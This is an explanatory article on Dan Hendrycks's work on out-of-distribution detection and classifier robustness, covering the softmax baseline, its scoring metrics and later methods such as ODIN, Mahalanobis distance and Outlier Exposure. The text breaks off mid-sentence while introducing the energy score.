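# Dan Hendrycks's robustness and out-of-distribution benchmarks, and the benchmark strategy that followed

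## How image classifiers were tested by 2016

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "goldfish" or "school bus", from a fixed list. Since 2012 the best classifiers have been neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure tunes the parameters until the program gives the right labels for a large set of example pictures. Researchers compare classifiers using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test pictures with known answers and an agreed way of scoring.

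Between 2016 and 2021, the American machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and various co-authors published a series of tests of how image classifiers behave on pictures unlike the ones they trained on, which the standard benchmarks did not measure. The best known are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R. All four are variations on ImageNet, the dataset that computer vision researchers then used to judge progress. Hendrycks went on to direct the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that has also made benchmarks a major part of its work. What the tests measured is easier to establish than how much they shaped this later strategy, but both questions require some background on how a classifier produces an answer and how researchers graded those answers around 2016.

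### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers that give the strength of red, green and blue at each point. A neural network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces a raw score for each category, called a logit, which can be positive or negative and is meaningful mainly in comparison with the other logits.

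A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of category k and $p_k$ is its probability. Suppose a classifier with three categories gives logits of 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "horse". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. If the logit for "dog" rises to 4, the probability of "dog" rises to 94%.

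In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against reading that 94% as a 94% chance of being right. The exponential grows so fast that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, and the output is seldom close to an even split, even for an input that fits no category. The probabilities also have to add up to 100% over the listed categories, which don't include "none of these", so a classifier for dogs, cats and horses will still divide 100% among those three when given a picture of a telephone. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, the network gave the digit it ranked highest an average probability of 91%.

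### ImageNet

The full ImageNet collection held more than 14 million labeled photographs by 2014, sorted into 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database of English concepts. The organizers of an annual competition drew up a smaller set, now usually called ImageNet-1K because it has 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, described how they built it. They queried image search engines with each category's synonyms, in several languages, and paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the category. A hand check of 1,500 test images found only five labeling mistakes. Some categories are too fine for most people to tell apart, since 120 of them are breeds of dog.

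From 2012 on, the set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Networks learn from the training images, and researchers use the validation images, whose labels are public, to compare designs. The organizers kept the test labels private, and entrants submitted their predictions to a server for scoring. The usual scores are top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's first choice is wrong, and top-5 error, the share for which the correct label is not among its five best guesses.

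The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2012, 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. The number of entrants grew from 21 teams in the first three years combined to 36 in 2014 alone. By then Russakovsky and colleagues could call the competition "the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition". It suited that role because everybody had the same data and the score was a single number, which kept improving. Hendrycks later recalled, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, that image tasks were then the main way of assessing progress in deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as a whole. Researchers gave little weight to a design's attractive mathematical properties if it didn't also score better.

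Nearly all of the later work uses two networks from this competition as reference points. One is the 2012 winner, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes it. AlexNet has about 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image.

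The other is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The paper addressed the problem that adding layers made ordinary networks worse. An 18-layer network had a top-1 validation error of 27.9% and a 34-layer one 28.5%, although the deeper network could in principle have copied the shallower one and had its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The paper introduced shortcuts that carry a block's input x around the block's layers and add it to their result, F(x). The block then outputs F(x) + x, so its layers only have to learn the correction F(x). With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. A combination of several such networks, with up to 152 layers, won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

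Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) reported in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that AlexNet had a top-1 error of 43.5% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50 had 23.9%. By this accepted measure, three years of work had cut mistakes by almost half.

### Training and test data from one source

All of these figures rest on the assumption that the test images come from the same source as the training images. The organizers gathered the validation and test images together, using the same search-and-vote procedure that had produced the training images, and split them at random. In statistical terms, the images come from one distribution, the imaginary pool from which a data-gathering procedure draws its examples. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data from the training distribution. Hendrycks and Dietterich write it as the probability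 that f(x) = y, where f is the classifier and the image x and its label y come from that distribution.

A classifier in use meets whatever the world sends it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use or testing, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes it as

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

Besides strange-looking pictures, the formula covers cases where the inputs stay the same but the right answers change. For example, if biologists reclassify a mushroom as a different species, every old photograph of it needs a new label. A shift may also do no harm. Its effect depends on what has changed and how the model responds, so researchers have to measure it.

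In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) had already warned that some datasets had become "closed worlds unto themselves", and that almost nobody checked whether an algorithm that did well on one dataset did well on another. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely read list of research problems, included robustness to differences between the training data and the data a system meets later. It gave an example that some of its authors had seen themselves, in which a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones and is often highly confident in its wrong answers. The confidence is worrying because people have no reason to step in when a system shows no sign that it is failing.

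*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on a new ImageNet test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped significantly even though the shift was very mild. The models kept almost exactly the same order, however, and each point gained on the old test set went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. These results support using ImageNet to rank models, but not relying on an ImageNet score to predict performance elsewhere.

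### Changed pictures, unfamiliar pictures and attacks

When test pictures can differ from training pictures, there are three questions to ask about a classifier, and a good answer to one does not guarantee good answers to the others.

One test is whether a classifier is still accurate on changed pictures. For example, the correct label for a picture of a dog in fog is still "dog", which is one of the labels the classifier can output.

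Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. If an animal classifier is shown a telephone, no label is right, so accuracy has no meaning. The classifier should instead give some signal, such as a low top probability, that the picture does not belong and that a person should look at it. *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks's 2022 doctoral dissertation, describes robustness as "withstanding change" and OOD detection as "detecting change". In it, Hendrycks, who helped fill the gap, recalls that in 2016 there was little work on detection with deep networks and that it had no connection to the mainstream effort on benchmarks like ImageNet.

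One test was whether a classifier could withstand an attacker's tiny alterations to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network misclassify a picture with a change that a person would hardly notice. They searched for the change that most increased the network's error. More surprisingly, the same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, defined adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" that lead to a confident wrong answer. They attributed these errors mainly to the largely linear way networks combine their inputs, which lets tiny changes to many thousands of pixels add up to a large change in a logit. Research on the subject continues,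 and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists many attacks, defenses and attempted explanations.

Security against a deliberate opponent has to be measured by worst-case accuracy, not average accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99 of 100 slightly altered copies of a photograph. Its average accuracy on the copies is 99%, but an attacker who can choose among them will always use the one it gets wrong, so its worst-case accuracy is zero. Average accuracy is the natural measure for bad weather and cheap cameras, because the changes they cause aren't chosen to fool the classifier.

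According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, adversarial examples, which test a classifier's worst case, had become so popular by about 2018 that much of the literature used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, even though new attacks often defeated new defenses quickly. Speech researchers instead concentrated on street noise, wind and background chatter, which are common and which their systems still handled poorly.

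### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is enough to test a classifier on changed pictures, but detecting unfamiliar pictures needs a different measure. If one picture in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99% of the time but useless. A detector also produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but raises more false alarms.

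Hendrycks and Gimpel used two measures that don't require picking a threshold, because both depend only on the order in which the detector ranks the pictures. Here are five pictures ranked from most to least suspicious by a made-up detector for the animal classifier. At each point in the list, "recall" is the share of all unfamiliar pictures that have been flagged, and "precision" is the share of flagged pictures that are unfamiliar.

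| Rank | Picture | Truth | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat in the dark | familiar | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| 2 | Telephone | unfamiliar | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Airplane | unfamiliar | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Dog | familiar | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| 5 | Horse | familiar | 2/2 | 2/5 |

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Here the positives are the two unfamiliar pictures and the negatives are the three familiar ones, which makes six pairs. The telephone and the airplane each score above the dog and the horse but below the cat, so four of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 67%. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correctly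 ordered pairs.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. A common way to compute it is to go down the list, note the precision at each unfamiliar picture, and average the results. In the table the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, so the AUPR is 58%. If the order had been telephone, cat, dog, airplane, horse, four of the six pairs would still be right and the AUROC would still be 67%. But the precisions would be 1 and 1/2, and the AUPR would rise to 75%, because AUPR gives more credit for getting the top of the list right.

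For large test sets, the chance level of AUPR equals the share of positive examples, which is 40% with this mix. With only five pictures, random orderings average about 59%, so this detector's score is no evidence that it beats chance. An AUPR is hard to interpret without knowing which class counts as positive and how common it is, because the chance level depends on both. If the familiar pictures are the positives and the list is read from the bottom up, the same ranking has an AUPR of 87% against a chance level of 60%, while the AUROC stays at 67%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported AUPR both ways, with the chance level beside it. They also offered a rough scale for AUROC, from "excellent" above 90% down to "fail" below 60%, which they called debatable.

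### Hendrycks's early career

Hendrycks began research in 2016. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted to write one ordinary machine learning paper "before I get into the safety stuff", and that he came upon GELU, a nonlinear function used inside network layers, in the first week of his first internship. Many large language models later adopted GELU. He worked on the 2016 detection paper at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), where his co-author Kevin Gimpel was based. He received a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018, according to the abstract of his talk *ML Safety*. He then earned a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, under Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. The committee for his 2022 dissertation also included Thomas Dietterich, his co-author on ImageNet-C. TIME reported that he founded the Center for AI Safety after his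 doctorate.

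## 2016: the softmax baseline for detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel released their detection paper in October 2016, and the International Conference on Learning Representations published a revised version in 2017. In the paper, they posed two problems about a trained classifier. One is to predict, without seeing the correct label, whether the classifier has mislabeled a given example. The other is out-of-distribution detection.

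To motivate the work, they wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is "of great concern to AI Safety" and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published four months earlier. Jacob Steinhardt, later one of Hendrycks's doctoral advisers, was a co-author of that paper. *Concrete Problems* set two goals for a model that meets a distribution shift. The model should often still perform well, and when it performs badly there should be some sign of this, so that the system can act cautiously or ask a person. Both papers give the example of a medical system whose confident but wrong diagnosis goes unchecked.

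*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposed experiments on noisy and accented speech, and suggested that a method would inspire confidence if it also worked for sentiment analysis and computer vision. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran experiments in all three areas. They didn't say this list guided their choice, so the overlap is only suggestive, but they stated the safety motivation in the first paragraph of their introduction.

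### One number for both tasks

The method uses a number that a classifier computes anyway:

$$s(x) = \max_k \; p(y = k \mid x)$$

Here p(y = k | x) is the softmax probability of class k for the input x. The score s(x) is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability a classifier gives its top class. A user picks a threshold t, accepts the classifier's answer when s(x) is at least t, and flags the input otherwise. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) writes the same rule with the sign reversed, flagging an input when −s(x) exceeds a cutoff, so that a higher score means a more suspicious input.

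Suppose the classifier for dogs, cats and horses gives one picture logits of 5, 2 and 1, which the softmax turns into a top probability of 0.94. A second picture gets logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, and its top probability is 0.51. The classifier's best guess is "dog" both times. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts that answer for the first picture and sends the second to a person.

The low score does not show what is wrong with the second picture. It could be a badly lit dog that looks a bit like a cat, or a fox. The baseline uses the same score both to predict errors and to detect unfamiliar inputs.

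The method needs no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score based on how far the full set of probabilities is from an even split, and its results closely matched those from the highest probability alone.

### Earlier rules for refusing to answer

The threshold rule was by then almost sixty years old. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Say that a wrong answer costs 1 and that handing the case to a person costs λ. If the probabilities are correct, answering costs 1 − max p on average, so handing the case over is cheaper whenever

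$$\max_k \; p(y = k \mid x) < 1 - \lambda$$

If a mistake counts ten times as heavily as a review, λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. The first picture above barely meets that threshold and the second does not.

Researchers had applied this rule to neural networks long before 2016. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, used it on a small network that identified crops in remote-sensing images of farmland near Feltwell, England. They also pointed out that Chow's proof that the rule is optimal assumes exactly correct probabilities, while a network only estimates them. If the estimates are too high for one category, a single threshold accepts too many of its doubtful cases. They gave each category its own threshold and got higher accuracy at the same rate of rejection, although they tuned the thresholds on the test data.

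Inputs that belong to none of the categories are a harder problem, because Chow's argument doesn't cover them. If the animal classifier is shown a telephone, no set of probabilities is correct, and nothing in the theory implies that the largest one will be small. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separate the two situations. "Ambiguity rejection" means declining a case in a region where the model tends to be wrong, for example because two categories overlap. "Novelty rejection" means declining a case too unlike the training data, and the work they cite on it goes back to 1985. The two terms correspond closely to the two tasks in the 2016 paper.

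Computer vision researchers had been studying unfamiliar categories under the name "open set recognition". In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) formally defined the problem and tested methods across Caltech 256 and ImageNet. In their example, a simple classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs with a flat boundary. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as a dog, including a raccoon that lies far from any dog in the training set. They proposed penalizing a classifier for assigning a known class to regions far from its training examples, a quantity they called open space risk.

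Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, came very close to the 2016 method. They put a threshold on AlexNet's softmax probabilities and tested it on 80,000 images: 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images, 15,000 from categories that the competition had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images, which look like nothing in particular to a person, to get confident answers from a network.

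Bendale and Boult judged the threshold a "relatively weak tool" and proposed replacing the softmax with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" category. OpenMax compares a new picture's raw scores with the average scores of correctly classified training pictures in its most likely categories, and shifts weight to "unknown" when the two are far apart. OpenMax handled 9,847 more pictures correctly than plain AlexNet, and 3,450 more than AlexNet with the best softmax threshold. The threshold alone therefore accounts for 6,397 of the gain, or about two thirds, even though the test included images made to defeat it.

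Hendrycks and Gimpel cite neither Chow nor these open-set papers. They called detection "underexplored", which is fair for deep networks in text and speech but less so for vision. Their contribution was mainly empirical. They measured how well an old rule worked with modern networks in several fields, on inputs for which nobody had a theoretical reason to trust it.

### Poor probabilities, useful rankings

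The digit classifier gave random noise an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 91%, but its MSP was still higher for a real digit than for a noise image about 90% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel built their method on this ordering, which is informative even though the individual probabilities are misleading.

Both facts can hold because a good classifier gives most familiar pictures probabilities even closer to 100%. If a typical digit scores 99.9% and a typical noise image scores 91%, a threshold of 95% separates them, even though 91% is far too high an estimate of the chance that the noise is a particular digit. In a more extreme case from the October 2016 draft, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, gave noise an average top probability of 98%, but the AUROC was still 84%.

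Wrong answers on familiar inputs followed the same pattern. In the draft, the top probability for misclassified test pictures averaged 85% on MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, and 78% on CIFAR-10. These averages were high for wrong answers, but still lower than the probabilities of most correct answers.

Users therefore can't set a threshold of 90% and expect the accepted answers to be at least 90% reliable. It is safer to run the classifier on familiar inputs and choose the threshold that flags, say, 5% of them. This fixes the false alarm rate, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar inputs will go undetected, because that depends on inputs nobody has collected yet. Ranking inputs by confidence falls well short of the hope in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for models that could estimate their own performance on new distributions.

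Researchers in open set recognition have a deeper objection. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult et al. (2019) wrote that "Uncertain is not unknown", and argued that a classifier may not be uncertain about an unfamiliar input. The 2016 results don't refute this. At an AUROC of 84%, a noise image gets a higher score than a real photograph about one time in six. A good average also doesn't limit how badly the method can do on a new kind of input, and the raccoon example suggests why. A classifier learns where its categories differ from each other, and an object absent from its training data can lie deep inside the region for "dog".

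### Results on images, text and speech

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested error prediction by measuring how well the MSP separated the test examples a network classified correctly from those it got wrong. The AUROC was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 categories. On text, it was 82% for a classifier that judged whether movie reviews were positive and 96% for a network that labeled parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*.

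Among the image tasks, the score was least informative on CIFAR-100, where the classifier made the most mistakes. The draft gives error rates of 25% on CIFAR-100, 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.5% on MNIST. A detector is most useful when the classifier is often wrong, so the high MNIST figure is less impressive than it looks.

AUPR gives another reason for caution. In the draft, the MNIST error detector had an AUROC of 98%, but its AUPR with errors as the positive class was only 44%. That was far better than the 1.5% expected by chance, but mistakes were so rare that a reviewer working down the list from the most suspicious digit would still, on average, have found more correct answers than mistakes.

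For OOD detection, they trained a network on one dataset and mixed that dataset's test examples with examples from other published datasets, examples from categories they had left out of training, or artificial noise. The table shows selected results.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Pictures of scenes from the SUN dataset | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Pictures of scenes from the SUN dataset | 91% |
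| Movie reviews | Product reviews | 95% |
| News stories on 40 subjects | Stories on 12 other subjects | 95% |
| Messages from 15 internet newsgroups | Messages from 5 other newsgroups | 75% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Tweets | 80% |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61% |
| English speech | The same speech with background noise | 98–100% |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85% |

The weblog result is hardly better than guessing. The network gave words in blogs an average top probability of 93%, against 81% for words in tweets. Hendrycks and Gimpel explained that the blogs were unusually close in style to the newswire text. They did not report the network's accuracy on blogs, so it is hard to tell whether the network handled blogs poorly and the detector missed this, or whether the network handled them fairly well.

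A telephone shown to an animal classifier has no right answer, and scenes shown to a CIFAR-10 network usually don't either. In several other rows, the inputs do have right answers. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on movie reviews can still be right about a product review, since both are positive or negative. A high AUROC in these rows means that the MSP reveals a change of source, which may or may not make the answers worse.

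The image tests are also a little easier than they look. One passage describes using the whole test set as the familiar examples, but the reported chance levels fit only the pictures that the network classified correctly. In the draft, familiar pictures made up 32% of the mix with SUN scenes for CIFAR-10 and 27% for CIFAR-100, but these shares would be equal if all 10,000 pictures in each test set had been used. Leaving out the misclassified pictures is defensible, since flagging an answer that was going to be wrong does no harm, but it probably raises the AUROC by removing many familiar inputs with low scores.

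The speech recognizer processed each recording in short steps and at most of them output a "blank" symbol with high confidence, whether or not the recording was normal, so Hendrycks and Gimpel dropped the blank's logit before computing the probabilities. They then added recorded noise from airports, restaurants, trains and similar places to the test speech. A listener could still hear the speakers clearly, but the recognizer's errors more than doubled, and the MSP separated noisy from clean recordings almost perfectly.

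The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of data. In the October draft, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SUN scenes was 80%. In the final version, which used a different network, it was 91%. An MSP result therefore applies to a particular trained classifier and can change a lot with a different one.

### The abnormality module

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a more elaborate detector to show that the baseline could be beaten. They first trained a classifier and a decoder together, using only familiar data. The decoder is a set of layers that reconstructs the original input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze both and added a small network, the abnormality module, which they trained to distinguish clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. The module uses, among other things, the squared difference between the input and its reconstruction, which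 should be larger for unfamiliar inputs.

For speech, the training distortions were white, pink and brown noise, which are synthetic sounds with different mixes of high and low frequencies. The tests used eight kinds of recorded background noise and a set of Chinese speech. The average AUROC over these nine tests was 80% for the MSP and 97% for the module. AUROC rose from 68% to 95% with restaurant noise and from 79% to 90% with Chinese speech.

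The MSP did much worse here than in the earlier speech test, where it had scored 98% or more on every type of noise. This test used a different type of network, which mislabeled 29.7% of the short slices of sound in clean speech and 30.4% in distorted speech. Because noise hardly affected the network's accuracy, its probabilities contained little sign of the distortion.

The module can thus detect a shift that has barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel thought this might be important in practice, and it would be if a small shift were the first stage of a larger one. It could also waste a lot of time, for example if a hospital system sent every scan from a new machine to a doctor even though the classifier read those scans as well as any others.

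The comparison also favors the module because it was trained on distorted examples and the MSP was not. The test distortions were different from the training ones, but they were also noises, and the module scored lowest on Chinese speech, which is not a distortion of English. On MNIST, training with blurred, rotated and noisy digits raised the average AUROC from 93% to 100%. In the draft, Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged that the module beat the baseline on only some tasks.

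### An invitation to beat a simple method

Later work in this line paid less attention to the module than to the way of testing. Hendrycks and Gimpel took unfamiliar inputs from existing datasets, so others could test a detector without collecting or labeling anything. A researcher could train on CIFAR-10, download the SUN scenes and compute an AUROC. But borrowed pictures may differ from the training data in obvious ways, which is one reason researchers later built harder sets for the purpose, such as ImageNet-O.

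They also advised other researchers to test new detectors on several kinds of data, such as digits, photographs, movie reviews and tweets, because success with images might not carry over to text. They recommended reporting AUROC and AUPR along with the classifier's accuracy, since a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for error detection. Researchers could choose their own networks and datasets, compute the MSP for those, and see whether their method did better, without having to match the exact numbers in the 2016 paper.

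This was a looser arrangement than the ImageNet competition, where everyone was tested on the same hidden images. It made sense for a score that varies so much between networks, and it kept the advice from going out of date as networks improved. But two papers could each beat the baseline without anyone knowing which method was better.

The paper may also have given the field its name. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) credits it with coining "out-of-distribution detection", but Hendrycks co-wrote that survey, so the credit is not independent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which shares a different author with that survey, dates the term to 2017, the year the paper was published at a conference.

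The term "out-of-distribution" was already in use. Bengio et al. (2011), in *Deep Learners Benefit More from Out-of-Distribution Examples*, used it for altered characters and material from related tasks, which they treated as extra training data to help a network learn rather than as something to detect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentioned "detecting out-of-distribution failures of a model" in June 2016. The October draft contains the phrase "out-of-distribution detection", but Hendrycks and Gimpel call the task "abnormality and normality detection" where they define it. The claim of coinage is plausible for the exact phrase as the name of a research task, but researchers had already studied the task itself for decades as novelty rejection and for several years as open set recognition.

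Other researchers soon proposed their own methods. By June 2017, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had started from the MSP and tried to improve on it. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) proposed another method and gave the same concern about AI safety as a reason for the work.

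## 2017 to 2026: attempts to beat the softmax baseline

ODIN builds on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and changes how the confidence score is calculated without changing the trained network. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with cropped pictures from Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar inputs. When each detector's threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar pictures, the MSP also accepted 34.7% of the unfamiliar ones, while ODIN accepted 4.3%.

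Researchers usually call this figure FPR95. It is a miss rate, so a perfect detector would score 0% and one that guessed would score 95%. Each of the main methods that followed ODIN addressed a particular weakness of the MSP and beat the MSP on average in its own paper's tests. It is much less clear whether any of them beats the MSP in general.

### ODIN: softer probabilities and a nudged picture

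ODIN divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With T = 1 this is the MSP, which depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the next-highest ones. For example, a classifier for dogs, cats and horses might give a picture of a dog logits of 10 for "dog", 8 for "cat" and 0 for "horse", and give a picture of a telephone logits of 10, 7.3 and 7.3. The top probability is 88% for both pictures. With T = 10, it is 46% for the dog and 40% for the telephone, because the softened softmax gives some weight to the dog's low "horse" logit.

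Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. A dog looks like a cat but nothing like a truck, so the other logits below its top one are spread out, while those of an unfamiliar picture tend to bunch together. At very high temperatures, the ranking depends only on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 2.7 for the telephone. Raising the temperature T above about 100 made little difference.

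ODIN also alters the picture slightly before scoring it:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\right)$$

This step moves every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. It reverses the adversarial attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, which moves pixels to lower the probability of the right answer. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap in confidence between the two.

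The 4.3% result came from a favorable case. On the same pictures, a different network, a 40-layer Wide ResNet, had a miss rate of 49.8% with the MSP and 36.7% with ODIN. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's categories and used the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs, ODIN reduced the miss rate only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Both sets of categories contain the same kind of small photograph, so a detector can't use low-level differences between datasets to tell them apart.

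They also chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they tested on. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) pointed out that this gives the method a separate ε for every test set, whereas a system in use has to work with one setting on inputs that nobody has seen. Liang and colleagues reported that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant, but a later experiment suggested that it mattered.

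### Distance from the training examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) reported that experiment in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They objected that the softmax output is "label-overfitted" and can be highly confident about an input far from all the training data, like the raccoon in Scheirer and colleagues' example.

Their score measures the distance to the training examples directly. It uses the features f(x), which are the numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for a picture. Each category c has an average feature vector μ_c, and all categories share a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The score is

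$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category. A deviation counts for more in a direction where the training examples vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance for the first but only 0.25 for the second.

The full method also slightly alters the input image, as ODIN does, and combines distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues tested it on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. At a 5% false alarm rate, the MSP detected 32% of the house numbers, the distance alone 55%, ODIN 87% and the full method 96%.

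These results again relied on tuning with examples from the unfamiliar test set. Lee and colleagues then tuned the methods on adversarial examples instead, which anyone can make from familiar pictures. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers caught fell from 92% to 42% for the Mahalanobis method and from 63% to 12% for ODIN. The MSP, which has no settings to tune, caught 20%. Much of the reported progress on this pair of datasets therefore depended on knowing the kind of unfamiliar picture in advance, although the Mahalanobis method still beat the MSP without that knowledge.

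### Training on outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, kept the MSP as the score and changed the classifier. Ordinary training never asks a network to be unsure about anything, so nothing makes its confidence fall on unfamiliar inputs. Outlier Exposure adds a large set of unrelated examples, the outliers, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the categories when it sees one:

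$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. The second is smallest when all K categories get equal probability. With three categories, the second term is 1.10 for an even split and 2.40 for logits of 5, 2 and 1. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

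For the CIFAR networks, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR and tested on other datasets, so the network did not train on the outliers it would later have to detect. Average AUROC rose on every task:

| Training data | MSP | MSP with Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 98% |
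| CIFAR-100 | 73% | 88% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 65% | 92% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 67% | 91% |
| 20 Newsgroups (messages) | 83% | 98% |
| Movie reviews | 62% | 89% |

The network learned to detect outliers quite different from those used in training. A house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs could detect emojis as outliers. But the training outliers had to be varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy versions of images instead, the network memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

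A common objection is that users may have no suitable outliers. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* rejects the method for steel inspection because examples of unknown defects aren't available. This objection is only partly right, since the outliers don't have to be the defects themselves. But training on web photographs may do little to help a network tell a new kind of crack from a known one.

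In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported a more serious drawback. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. The outliers improved detection on most test sets, though not on handwritten digits, but they reduced accuracy on altered and re-collected pictures of the same ten categories by more than 10%. A network that has learned to be unsure about anything unusual may also be unsure about unusual pictures of familiar categories, such as a dog in fog. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures also fell. Hendrycks and colleagues had avoided this by choosing a λ that had a negligible effect on that accuracy.

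### The size of the logits

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and so discards their overall level. Two later scores restore it. MaxLogit is simply the highest logit. The energy score is

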